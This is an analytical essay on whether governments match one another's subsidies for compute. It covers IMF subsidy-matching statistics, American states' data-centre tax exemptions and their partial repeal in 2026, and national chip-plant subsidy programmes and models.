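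Border comparisons use places that face the same national conditions but differ in their exposure to a rival. When East passes an exemption, West's counties along the border have more to lose than its distant counties. If only the border counties then cut their taxes on data centres, a nationwide boom cannot explain the difference, though a local one could, for instance if a major fibre route runs along the border.

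Timing helps too, because a response must come after whatever provoked it, unless officials anticipated it. Researchers can check whether the supposed followers were moving the same way beforehand. But sequence alone is weak evidence. If a boom prompts every legislature to act, one that meets every year will tend to act before one that meets every other year, and the slower state will look like a follower.

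Researchers can also ask officials why they acted. Manski lists such explanations as a source of evidence, alongside experiments and observed behaviour. They are useful but not neutral, since a minister who wants money for a subsidy has good reason to cite one offered by a rival.

A government may also respond to a neighbour's policy with a different kind of policy. If a state answers a neighbour's tax relief with cheap power, a study of tax relief alone will find no response. *Chasing the Smokestack* (Fredriksson, List and Millimet, 2003) examined American states between 1977 and 1994 with this possibility in mind. Foreign governments, for example, often answer Chinese subsidies with tariffs. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* estimates that an extra percentage point of subsidy raises a Chinese firm's revenue over five years by 1.2% without controlling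 for the tariffs and by 1.5% after controlling for them. Retaliation thus removes about a fifth of the gain, or a quarter by VoxChina's calculation, which divides by the smaller number.

### The 74% figure

The broadest evidence on matching between countries comes from Global Trade Alert, a project that has recorded government measures affecting foreign businesses since November 2008. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use its records to study industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen firms, industries or activities.

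People often quote these economists as finding that rivals match about 74% of major economies' subsidies within a year. The figure is genuine. Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, report a 73.8% probability that a subsidy for a product in one major economy "is met with" a subsidy for the same product in another within a year. It is the average of six pairings among China, the European Union and the United States, based on measures from January 2021 to December 2023. The individual rates vary widely:

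| First to subsidise | China follows | EU follows | US follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | – | 93% | 82% |
| **European Union** | 66% | – | 72% |
| **United States** | 55% | 74% | – |

The number measures only how often one subsidy came after another, although the phrase "is met with" implies a reply. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the second government would have subsidised the product anyway. A government that subsidised a product at random moments, 1.35 times a year on average, would follow 74% of its rivals' subsidies within a year without knowing about any of them. The speed is also a reason to doubt that these subsidies are replies, because the average is already above 60% after six months and many governments need longer than that to design and approve a new programme.

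*Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) extends this kind of count back to 2009 and forward to 2024 for the same three economies. Between 2009 and 2016, roughly one third to two thirds of their subsidies came within twelve months of a rival's subsidy for the same product. After 2020, the share was often 60% to 80% or more. This looks like stronger matching, which Martín Espejo describes as escalation.

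But the number of measures also rose, from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to nearly 1,900 a year in 2022–2024, and when subsidies are more frequent, more of them follow a rival's by chance. Suppose subsidies come at random and half of them follow a rival's within a year. If every government then subsidises 1.7 times as often, about 70% will follow a rival's within a year, although no government has become more responsive. The rise in the share is therefore about what the rise in activity alone would produce. Matching may have caused some of that activity, but this cannot be determined from the order of the subsidies.

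### The reversal around 2020

The IMF economists Evenett and colleagues also ran regressions in their 2024 paper and found that governments introduced more measures in 2023 for products that other governments had targeted the year before. They could not control for shocks that affect a product everywhere, because the number of measures by other governments for a given product is nearly the same for every country. A worldwide chip shortage, for example, would lead many governments to subsidise chips in both years, which would produce the same result.

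*Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding design. It tested whether a country added more measures for a product when other countries had more in place the year before, averaging the other countries' measures with more weight on those that export more of the product. The dataset covers 34,248 measures by 75 jurisdictions between 2009 and 2023, and the regressions use the roughly 85% that favour local firms. They control for anything that affects a product worldwide in a given year, anything that affects a whole country in a given year, and any lasting preference a country has for a product.

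Evenett and colleagues found that other countries' support turned from a negative to a positive predictor of a country's new measures around 2020, a change they call suggestive of tit-for-tat. The coefficient was −0.38 for 2014–2020, 0.16 for 2015–2021 and 0.45 for 2017–2023, and it was negative in every earlier period they tested. Taken literally, the latest figure means that an increase of one measure in other countries' average stock was associated with 0.45 more new measures the next year. The coefficient relates a country's new measures to the stock that others have built up, so it is not an estimate of ρ.

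The result weakens when they divide the data. The separate coefficients for rich and poorer countries are both negative before 2020 (−0.10 and −0.16), but afterwards both are about 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also divide the measures by motive, using a language model to infer the motives for the years before 2023. The coefficient stays negative for climate and competitiveness measures and is positive only for measures aimed at national security or secure supply chains. They attribute the reversal to this last group, yet its coefficient was already positive before 2020 and then fell from 0.011 to 0.004. Security measures became more common, which may explain part of the overall change, but these estimates do not show that security rivals became more responsive to one another.

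The average of other countries' measures also poses a problem. For one product in one year, it differs between countries only because each country's average excludes that country's own measures and exports. Suppose three countries export equal amounts and have 9, 6 and 3 measures in place. The averages they face are 4.5, 6 and 7.5, so a country with one more measure than another faces an average exactly half a measure lower. The regression also controls for a country's own measures, so with equal exports no variation would be left to estimate a response from. Countries actually export unequal amounts, and the estimate relies on those differences. Removing worldwide shocks to a product was right, but it also removed most of the variation that could have shown a response.

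Martín Espejo (2026) reports in *Subsidising the Chokepoint* that the share of European Union subsidies going to advanced or dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) was at most 50% through 2022 and rose to 75% in 2023–2024. He names the pandemic, the chip shortage and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as causes, all of which also affected other economies. But he gives most weight to the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises clean technology and that Europeans feared would draw investment to the United States. This is a plausible neighbour effect with a clear mechanism, but the count of subsidies cannot separate it from the other three causes.

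In *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026) use a trade model to estimate that subsidies raise net exports in strategic sectors, especially China's, and reduce the exports of competing economies. But these losses alone do not give a government a reason to match the subsidies.

None of these studies isolates compute. The regressions cover physical goods, including chips and servers but not rented computing time, and pool them with products such as steel and medicines. They also ignore the size of each measure, so a small grant counts as much as a programme worth billions. The IMF data end in 2023 and Martín Espejo's figures on sequences end in 2024, before most of the spending on AI. Governments may respond more strongly to one another in a fast-growing industry like AI than they do for the average product, but these data are too early and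 too broad to show whether they do.

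## American states competing for data centres

American states should be the easiest place to see governments matching one another's compute subsidies, since a company can often build the same data centre in any of several states. Area Development, a magazine about choosing business sites, counted about 17 states that passed incentives designed for data centres between 2005 and early 2014. *States competing for data centers extend $1.5B in tax breaks* (Lieb, 2015), an Associated Press analysis, reported at least 23 by September 2015. Reason Foundation counts 38 states that passed incentives between 2008 and 2025. In 37 of them the main benefit is a sales-tax exemption on equipment, and the other, Montana, has no sales tax to waive. The counts use slightly different definitions, but together they show that an unusual policy spread to most states in under two decades.

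### How the exemptions spread

In 2009 Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia for a data centre. North Carolina looked like the favourite until Apple indicated that it preferred Virginia. North Carolina's legislature then quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million to Apple over three decades, and won the project. Virginia passed its own exemption for computer equipment to look more competitive to the next company. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study of Georgia's exemption for that state's auditors, recounts the episode, which fits Walczak's account of why Virginia acted. Each legislature was responding to a particular rival over a particular project, which is much better evidence of a neighbour effect than two similar laws passed in the same year.

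A former limestone mine in Kansas City, Missouri, offered data centres cool air, rock walls, plenty of electricity and fibre-optic cables, but no tax breaks. Lieb reports that several companies chose neighbouring Kansas instead and that at least one major project went to North Carolina. The head of the company marketing the site said that some people would not come to look. The mine won its first data centre in 2014, with a projected $15.5 million of tax breaks, mostly from local governments. Three or four people worked there at any given time. Missouri later passed an exemption covering computers, equipment and utilities. The order of events suggests that the state was responding to Kansas, though the mine had already attracted a data centre without the exemption.

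States also competed by relaxing the conditions for their exemptions. About a third of states lowered their eligibility requirements between 2012 and 2016, according to a survey that Justice and Shepherd cite. In 2022, Georgia lowered the requirements in its smallest counties from $100 million of investment and 20 jobs to $25 million and five jobs. Tennessee has cut its usual investment threshold from $250 million to about $100 million.

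The spread of fast internet connections across the country also pushed states towards exemptions, because it let companies build data centres far from technology hubs, wherever power was cheap. Many legislatures would have been drawn to exemptions for this reason even if they had ignored their neighbours. Companies could also more easily choose another state, which gave legislatures more reason to match their neighbours' exemptions. Statistical studies of these exemptions have mostly measured how much investment they attract, and the evidence that one exemption led to another still comes largely from individual cases such as Apple's.

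### What states get when they bid

The most careful estimates of what such bidding achieves cover other industries as well. *Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) models a company's choice of state as an English auction, in which bidders raise their offers until only one remains. The data cover about 400 subsidy deals between 2002 and 2017, including the runner-up in each contest. As in the two-region example, the winner has to offer just enough to match the runner-up's offer, after adjusting for differences between the sites.

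That rule lets Slattery use the deals to infer what companies want. Suppose two identical car plants go to Alabama for $100 million and to Ohio for $140 million, with South Carolina the runner-up both times. If the two winning states differ only in their labour laws, Alabama's labour law is worth $40 million to the company. Comparing many deals in this way gives a dollar value for each feature of a state. For example, a winning state whose corporate tax rate is one percentage point higher has to pay another $11 million in subsidy for a manufacturing plant of average size. Slattery can then use these values to infer how much each state was willing to pay and where each plant would have gone if no state had been allowed to bid.

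About half of the companies would have chosen a different state if bidding had been banned, according to *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery's summary in Microeconomic Insights. Bidding raises the combined value to companies and states by about 4%, because some plants move to states where they are worth more. The states as a group still lose, because they paid over $40 billion and gained about $13 billion in return. The companies took the whole combined gain, plus about $27 billion from the states. Allowing conservatively for the cost of the consultants who run these contests cuts the 4% gain to 1.2%, and the rest would quickly disappear if states slightly overestimated what a plant is worth. Governors facing re-election also pay more for a manufacturing plant than other governors.

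These numbers are at best a rough guide to data centres. The average company in the sample promised 1,400 jobs, while a data centre rarely employs more than 100 people. Slattery studied packages that states negotiated with one company at a time, not general exemptions like those most data centres receive. The model also assumes that the runner-up's offer sets the price, so it measures the consequences of matching without testing whether states match each other's offers.

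### What the exemptions cost

Legislatures approved the exemptions when they expected them to be cheap.

| State | First estimate | Recent figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ohio** | $130–136 million a year | Over $1.5 billion in 2025 | More than 11 times |
| **Texas** | $14.6 million for 2014–15 | $3.3 billion forecast for 2028–29 | About 226 times |
| **Virginia** | $2.1 million a year | $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025 | About 900 times |

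The Ohio figures come from WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks* (2026), which also reports a cost of nearly $555 million in 2024, so the cost almost tripled in a single year. National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* (2026) gives the Texas figures, each for a two-year budget. Texas has certified 138 data centres for the exemption, 59 of them in 2026, and six of the first 20 that auditors reviewed did not meet the law's requirements. The Virginia figures come from The Commonwealth Institute, a research group that studies the state's budget.

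The forecasts failed because an exemption is a percentage of whatever companies choose to spend, usually with no cap, and AI multiplied that spending. At least 14 states do not disclose the revenue they lose to data centres, according to Good Jobs First, cited in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). Illinois stopped reporting an annual figure in fiscal 2023, as its number of exempt projects grew from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024.

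Two totals are reported for Virginia's data centre sales tax exemption in fiscal 2025, $1.6 billion and $1.94 billion. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Virginia’s data center tax abatement surges to estimated $1.6 billion* gives the smaller one. The larger one, usually rounded to $1.9 billion, covers both state and local sales tax, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers* (2026), whose headline figure refers to something else. The smaller total most likely leaves out the local share. Data centres made $33.2 billion of exempt purchases that year, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Virginia's 1% local sales tax on those purchases would be $0.33 billion, almost exactly the difference between the two totals. The larger total is also 5.8% of the purchases, which is consistent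 with combined tax rates of 5.3% in much of Virginia and 6% in Northern Virginia, where most of the data centres are.

Because of the exemptions, data centres face very different tax rates from state to state. A Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times cites a comparison of 15 states by the accounting firm EY. At the end of 2025, Ohio had the lowest effective tax rate on data centres after incentives, at 1.2%, and California, which has no such exemption, had the highest, at 16.9%. Companies have still built many data centres near Silicon Valley without incentives, so tax differences do not determine the location of every project.

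### Georgia's two evaluations

Whether an exemption was worth its cost depends heavily on the but-for share, the fraction of subsidised investment that would not have come without the subsidy. Georgia has published two evaluations of its exemption, and they use very different shares.

When evaluators first studied the exemption in 2022, too few companies had used it for the state to release any data. They therefore assumed that 90% of the investment by companies using it would not have happened otherwise, a figure from a 2019 study by Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC. This was compatible with what industry representatives had told them, that an exemption might not be enough to secure a deal but the lack of one could prevent it.

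For the 2025 evaluation, Justice and Shepherd used state records on 34 data centres and a commercial database of data centres in all 50 states. Their fixed-effects model controls for each state's lasting characteristics, such as its exposure to hurricanes, and for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers, which change over time. They estimated the but-for share at 30%, meaning that about 70% of Georgia's data-centre activity would have come without the incentive.

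Exempting $1 billion of servers from a 6% sales tax costs the state $60 million. If the but-for share (the share of investment that would not have come without the exemption) is 90%, the state gains $900 million of investment at a cost of 6.7 cents per dollar. If the share is 30%, it gains $300 million at 20 cents per dollar, three times the cost, and $42 million of the relief goes to companies that would have bought their servers in Georgia anyway.

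The 30% figure deserves more confidence than the 90% figure, which Georgia's evaluators never tested on Georgia. But it is still uncertain, partly because the researchers measured data-centre activity by employment, some of which they estimated from floor space. A state may also pass or widen an exemption because its officials expect a boom, so the model could attribute to the exemption some growth that would have happened anyway.

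The but-for share also seems to fall over time. Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* that Minnesota's share dropped from 50% in 2013 to 24% in 2024. They think exemptions may lose their effect as neighbouring states pass their own or loosen their requirements. If so, these exemptions are closer to strategic substitutes than the bidding model implies. But the share could also fall because a place that already has skilled workers and suppliers keeps attracting data centres whatever its neighbours do, as Northern Virginia has done.

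Both estimates describe what happens if one state acts alone. If Georgia repealed its exemption, some of the 30% would go to South Carolina or Tennessee. If all the states repealed theirs, companies would have no cheaper state to move to, and much less investment would leave Georgia. Exemptions therefore probably add a much smaller share of investment to the country as a whole than any one state would lose by repealing its exemption alone.

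### The case for keeping them

Georgia's exemption lost the state an estimated $474 million in 2025, and the state recovered only about 9 cents of each dollar in extra tax. Georgia's evaluators, Justice and Shepherd, still estimate that the exemption adds more to the state's economy than public spending would. Over 2018–2030, they expect each dollar of lost revenue to produce $2.86 of value added, a measure that includes wages and profits as well as tax, even with a but-for share of 30%. Collecting the money and spending it on public services would have produced $1.32. On their estimates, the exemption would fall behind public spending only at a but-for share below about 15%.

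Most of that benefit comes from construction, so it depends on companies continuing to build. In Minnesota, where construction slowed, the exemption produced $0.98 of value added per dollar, while public spending would have produced $1.19. Georgia's forecast assumes the current boom lasts until 2030.

Virginia's officials also point to the size of the industry. Data centres support about 74,000 jobs and add $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, mostly through construction, according to JLARC. Virginia Business reports that they accounted for 84% of the capital investment in projects that the state's development agency announced between fiscal 2022 and 2024. These figures cover the whole industry, so they do not show how much of it Virginia would lose by charging sales tax.

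A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce makes this mistake less obviously. It reports that Ohio's incentives return $2.10 in tax for every dollar forgone. According to the Georgia evaluation's summary of the study, data centres paid about $5.2 billion in state and local taxes between 2017 and 2024, and the incentives produced a net gain of $2.7 billion. That implies the incentives cost $2.5 billion, and $5.2 billion divided by $2.5 billion is about 2.1. The study has apparently credited the incentives with all the tax that data centres paid, which assumes a but-for share of 100%. At 30%, the return would be about 63 cents per dollar forgone.

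Local governments have a stronger argument for state exemptions, because they often collect property tax on equipment that the state has exempted from sales tax. Quincy, a rural town in Washington State, does not exempt data centres from property tax. Lieb found that its local revenue more than quadrupled in a decade and helped to pay for a library and a justice centre. In Kentucky, a tax lawyer told Leddy (2026), in *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*, that a 3% local tax on energy could more than double the funding per pupil in one of the state's smallest school districts if a 650-megawatt data centre opened there. Places like these can benefit greatly from a state exemption because the whole state shares its cost.

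Evidence on jobs is mixed. A Georgia Tech study that Hong describes found that when a data centre opens, local employment rises by about 3.5% and household income by 2%. *A Data Center Study* (2025), from the Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research, found almost no local economic effects in Texas, with one possible exception.

Defenders also argue that companies need to be able to rely on a state's promises. Companies plan data centres over decades, and Georgia's evaluators warn that uncertainty about tax may put them off building a large campus even where the exemption did not first attract them. In Virginia, the House Republican leader Terry Kilgore said that the state had to keep its word or lose its appeal to business, according to WVTF's *Legislators, advocates on Virginia’s new data center tax and regulation scheme* (2026). This argument supports honouring existing agreements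 more than it supports signing new ones.

### The retreat of 2026

By April 2026, legislators in 28 states had introduced bills to scale back or modify their data centre tax incentives, and at least nine states had considered repeal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *States Reconsider Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Many of these bills failed, but several states changed their incentives.

Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, had vetoed an attempt to end the state's data-centre exemption because he worried about Ohio's competitiveness. But in May 2026 he stopped accepting new applications, after the news outlet Signal Ohio reported the cost and voters reacted angrily. A bill to regulate the industry died a month later. Another, which would end new exemptions from October 2027, had its first hearing in November, leaving legislators only weeks to pass it. Illinois stopped processing new agreements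 on July 1. New Jersey's Senate voted unanimously in 2024 for a $500 million data-centre tax credit, and in 2026 it voted 35–4 to cancel the remaining $250 million.

Washington State has ended its tax exemption for replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. By early December, Governor Bob Ferguson was also proposing to remove the last exemption for new data centres (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). The proposal would raise a further $25 million a year and needs the legislature's approval.

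Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data centres but added a temporary tax on their electricity. Senators had wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early, and the dispute held up the state budget for months. Under the compromise, data centres pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, and the state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly would owe about $96 million a year before any refund. At the server costs in Epoch AI's model, the exemption saves the owner of the same facility well over $1 billion each time they fill it with new equipment. Even if the electricity tax raises the full $600 million a year, that will be less than a third of what the exemption cost the state in fiscal 2025.

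Texas may go further and repeal its exemption. Legislators filed at least five bills to do so on November 9, the first day of filing for the 2027 session, and by that evening 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed one of them. None of these bills is law yet.

Other states have kept their exemptions. Industry advisers quoted in Hindustan Times expect repeals elsewhere to push projects towards Indiana, West Virginia and Wyoming. Kentucky created its exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, and the tax lawyer who spoke to Leddy said dozens of data centres were coming to the state. Kentucky is a slightly weaker exception, though, because it made both changes before most of the retreat from exemptions, and its two largest cities have since called for a pause in data-centre development.

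### Are states following one another down?

If the exemptions spread through competition, their removal could spread the same way. But the wave of repeals could also be explained by pressures that several states face at once, such as rising power bills or angry voters.

The timing suggests that the states were responding to a shared shock. State legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and over 100 local communities have enacted moratoriums, according to Brookings (2026). Bills to curb the incentives were already before 28 legislatures when Ohio froze its exemption in May. Legislators in those states cannot have been responding to Ohio's decision, though they may have encouraged one another.

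Geography supports the same conclusion. If repeal spread by removing competitive pressure, Ohio's neighbours should have been among the first to follow it, but Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky have kept their exemptions. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke the state's exemption, but a vote in one chamber does not change the law. Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Virginia do not border Ohio. With so few cases this is only a rough test, but it shows no sign of repeal spreading between neighbours.

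Officials mostly explain their decisions by conditions in their own states. Joan Huffman, who filed the Texas Senate's repeal bill, argued that the subsidy cost far more than the legislature had voted for, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*. Louise Lucas, who led the campaign for repeal in Virginia's Senate, spent months arguing that data centres were raising household energy bills. People mention neighbouring states mainly when arguing against repeal, as DeWine did in his veto and Virginia's data-centre lobby did when it objected to the electricity tax. Competition between states therefore seems to have slowed the retreat from subsidies.

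Whether data centres raise electricity prices is less certain than the political debate implies. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that they modestly lowered average retail rates in the United States between 2015 and 2024, probably because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. It estimates that growth in data centres between 2019 and 2024 reduced rates for the average household customer by about 6%. The Georgia Tech study, however, found that electricity prices in the surrounding area rose by about 5% after a data centre began operating. Both results can be true, because the first study's estimates are based on averages across whole states.

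Conditions may also have changed since 2024, as the first study warns they could if supply became tight. Justice and Shepherd cite an estimate that data-centre demand helped to add $9.3 billion to consumers' costs in 2025 on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, New Jersey, most of Ohio and part of Illinois. These four states, which all retreated, therefore shared a rise in power costs. But power costs alone do not explain which states retreated, because PJM also serves West Virginia and parts of Indiana and Kentucky, which kept their exemptions, while Texas and Washington are on other grids.

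The cost of the exemption itself explains more. Virginia, Texas and Ohio were each losing, or about to lose, more than $1 billion a year in tax revenue. If the share of data centres that came only because of the exemption in Georgia is typical, most of that revenue was lost on data centres that would probably have come anyway. As the bidding model predicts, a general exemption is a worse bargain for these three states than for states with few data centres, such as West Virginia and Wyoming.

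Voters in many states were angry, regardless of how much the exemptions cost. WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026) reports that on November 3, Ohio voters passed all 21 local ballot questions that restricted or blocked data centres. One tax adviser quoted in Hindustan Times calls the opposition a passing fad that will be over in two years. If he is right, states that have paused their exemptions can restore them just as quickly, and the bidding could resume.

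States may still be learning from one another in a way that the timing and location of the bills would not show. *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that opponents of the exemptions cite evidence that much construction would happen without them. Georgia and Minnesota both published such evidence in December 2025, just before the wave of bills, and legislators in any state could have used it.

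The retreat raises the price of compute for AI developers more slowly than one might expect from the number of bills, because most of the measures apply only to new projects. Ohio's contracts with Amazon, Meta and Google protect any data centre they build in the state, until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively. A newcomer that builds there during the freeze pays sales tax on its servers, while these three companies do not.

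## National governments competing over chips and computing capacity

National governments compete for chip plants and data centres much as American states do, but unlike states, they can also tax a rival's exports, block chip sales to it or penalise their own companies for building abroad. None of these responses makes compute cheaper, and some make it more expensive. Governments compete over both where companies make chips and who gets to use the computers that contain them, and the two kinds of competition work differently.

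### Subsidies for chip plants

In the 1980s, the American government decided to emulate parts of Japan's chip policy, according to *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024). Japan had given its chip makers tax breaks and, between 1976 and 1979, helped them pool their research so that they did not all pay for the same work. By 1990, five of the world's ten largest chip companies were Japanese, up from three in 1980. The US Defense Department also funded joint research, giving $100 million a year for five years from 1988 to SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip companies.

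In 1986, under threat of American tariffs, Japan agreed to limit its chip exports and to let American companies supply 20% of its market by 1992. When Japan missed its goals, the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese computers and televisions. The agreement kept chip prices up, which helped companies in South Korea and Taiwan enter the market profitably with support from their own governments. Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999. After the Asian financial crisis, the United States, Japan and the European Union all put anti-subsidy duties on Korean memory chips.

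Governments returned to chip subsidies on a much larger scale after 2020. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues searched Global Trade Alert's records for policies that mention chips, checked each one by hand and looked up how much money it involved. Their paper, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026), identifies 58 policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. The table shows most of the large national programmes and the sums governments announced.

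| Year | Government | Programme | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | China | National investment fund for chips (the "Big Fund") | $47 billion |
| 2020–21 | Japan | Three programmes | $14.9 billion |
| 2021 | South Korea | Korean New Deal | $72 billion |
| 2021 | India | Programme for chip and display plants | $17.5 billion |
| 2021–22 | Germany and France | One national programme each | $6.7 billion |
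| 2022 | United States | CHIPS and Science Act | $39 billion |

Subsidy payments can lag far behind announcements. The American government had paid $13.1 billion by April 2026, about 42% of the grants it had awarded, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The Commerce Department pays companies as they reach agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment.

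Most of the CHIPS Act awards date from the Biden administration. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 it added nine projects, which received $765 million in grants, including about $540 million for mining, metals and magnets. The department also cancelled $7.8 billion of awards for chip research. In October 2026 it announced $389 million of new research awards in return for minority stakes in the companies, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*.

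When a government takes shares in return for a grant, the subsidy is smaller. GAO reports that USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, received $277 million and gave the government shares valued at $277 million. If that valuation is right, the government gave nothing away, though the company may still have gained if private investors would have wanted more shares for the same money. Intel also gave the government shares, and in return the government dropped Intel's remaining milestones. Intel's six projects will now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs.

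Japan, South Korea and India all announced large sums for their chip programmes before the US Congress passed the CHIPS Act. This order is only weak evidence that the United States was responding to them, because a worldwide chip shortage was pushing all four countries toward subsidies. The IMF's counts of subsidies that follow one another have the same weakness.

The reasons governments gave also do not establish whether they were copying each other's subsidies. Goldberg and colleagues recorded the stated goals of all 58 policies, many of which had more than one. Economic growth and development appears in 38, international competitiveness in 23, resilience in 10 and national security in six. A government that wants to be competitive has rivals in mind, but it may be more worried about their factories and engineers than their subsidies. SEMATECH remains better evidence of copying than any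 of these stated goals.

### Is China an outlier?

China announced or provided far more support for chips than any other country between 2010 and 2022, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that the amount was not unusual for the size of its economy. They calculate that China's total support over the period came to $42 per $1,000 of its average annual GDP, compared with $51 for South Korea.

This comparison depends heavily on the $72 billion attributed to the Korean New Deal, a broad recovery programme. Without it, Korea's figure would be about $3 per $1,000 of GDP. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion comes to only about $2 per $1,000 of American GDP, which averaged roughly $19 trillion. The Chinese figure is also uncertain. Most of it is a market-research firm's estimate of provincial spending, and Goldberg and colleagues do not know how the firm produced it or whether it counts some of the Big Fund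 twice. The Big Fund alone comes to about $4 per $1,000.

Their second measure uses chip prices rather than announcements to estimate the cost of making a wafer in each country. After allowing for wages, quality and the type of chip, it treats any remaining cost advantage over Taiwan as a production subsidy. By this measure, subsidies cut costs by 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China and 4.3% in the United States.

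That supports the conclusion more strongly, although the method would also count cheap electricity or land as a subsidy. The analysis covers 2004–2019 and leaves out memory chips, in which South Korea specialises. China's subsidies for chip production may therefore have been ordinary before 2020. The evidence for later years is much thinner, and none of it covers the AI boom.

### When a rival's subsidy helps

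Chip plants become cheaper to run with practice. To measure how quickly, Goldberg and colleagues used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about wafer prices. In their model, the cost of a wafer is proportional to

H^(−0.36),

where H is the producer's experience with that type of chip. When experience doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−0.36), or about 0.78. This is the learning rate of about 22%.

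Compared with making a wafer of the chip itself, a producer gains 18% as much experience from making a wafer of another type, and 14% as much from a wafer of the same type made in another country. In the 2025 version of the study, the figure for foreign wafers was only about 5%, so it is sensitive to the method.

The estimate of how much chipmakers learn from foreign producers relies on the prices latecomers charge. When Chinese plants started making one generation of chips, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese plants had at first, and their prices then fell more slowly. Latecomers in other countries followed the same pattern with another generation. The model attributes part of the low starting price to what the leaders had already learned. If the model lets producers learn only from their own output of the same chip, the estimated learning rate drops to 4.5%. Subsidies for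 the first years of production could also explain low starting prices, and Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out.

Suppose a home producer has made 10 million wafers of one type and the rest of the world has made 70 million. Ignoring other types, and counting each foreign wafer as 0.14 of a domestic one, the home producer's experience is 10 + 0.14 × 70 = 19.8 million. If a foreign subsidy leads to another 10 million foreign wafers, its experience rises to 21.2 million and its costs fall by 2.4%. Making another 10 million wafers itself would have cut its costs by 13.7%.

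But the foreign subsidy also takes customers from the home producer. In the export model, a subsidy that raises the foreign firm's output by two units lowers the home firm's by one. Two extra foreign wafers give the home producer 0.28 wafers' worth of experience, but it loses one wafer's worth by making one fewer itself, so it learns less than it would without the subsidy. It learns more only if foreign output rises by more than about seven wafers for each one it loses.

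Chip buyers are more likely to gain, because the subsidy and learning from production both lower prices. Many of the companies that design chips and pay foreign plants to make them are based in the United States, so a foreign subsidy can help Nvidia while hurting Intel. Buyers gain less if the subsidised producer comes to dominate the market and raises its prices.

Learning from foreigners also slightly weakens the case for matching their subsidies. After the foreign expansion in the example, making 10 million more wafers at home would cut costs by 13.0% instead of 13.7%. The home government gets less for its money, which makes the two subsidies strategic substitutes. Fear of losing the industry could easily outweigh this effect. In February 2026, Goldberg and colleagues were still simulating a subsidy race between two countries to see whether learning would make it good for the world as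 a whole.

### Insuring against a break in trade

Governments also subsidise chip plants in case they lose access to foreign ones. In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) finds that the CHIPS Act's 25% subsidy for chip plants is the best rate for the United States if the probability of a trade disruption is 35%, and that the subsidy would then raise American welfare by 6%.

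Companies in Miao's model invest in research and decide where to build plants before they know whether trade will break down. If it does, they can sell chips only where they have a plant; otherwise, they can ship them anywhere. Companies can advance only one generation at a time, but those behind the leader pay 22% of its unit cost of research because they learn from it. A plant costs 7.5% more to build in the United States than in East Asia, and American buyers account for 25% of world demand.

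The last of these numbers helps to explain why the risk matters so much. Suppose everyone who can buy from a new American plant benefits in proportion to their demand. When trade is open, Americans get 25% of the benefit. When trade breaks down, they get all of it. If p is the chance of a breakdown, their expected share is

25% + 75% × p,

which is 40% at a risk of 20% and 51% at a risk of 35%. American taxpayers bear the whole cost of the subsidy at any level of risk. This is much simpler than Miao's model, but the logic is similar.

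The best subsidy rate also depends on how many companies can make advanced chips. At a 20% risk, with technology held fixed, it is 9.4% with two such companies and 19.7% with one. The rate is higher with one company because a monopolist builds too little capacity.

The 35% risk is a break-even point, not a forecast, so an official who put the risk at 10% should conclude from the model that the subsidy was too generous. Companies have also received subsidies of more than 25%, because the Act offers grants on top of its 25% tax credit. For example, GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, was to receive up to $1.5 billion towards $13 billion of investment, which adds about 12%. Congress raised the tax credit to 35% in 2025. In Miao's model, only a risk above 35% would justify these higher rates.

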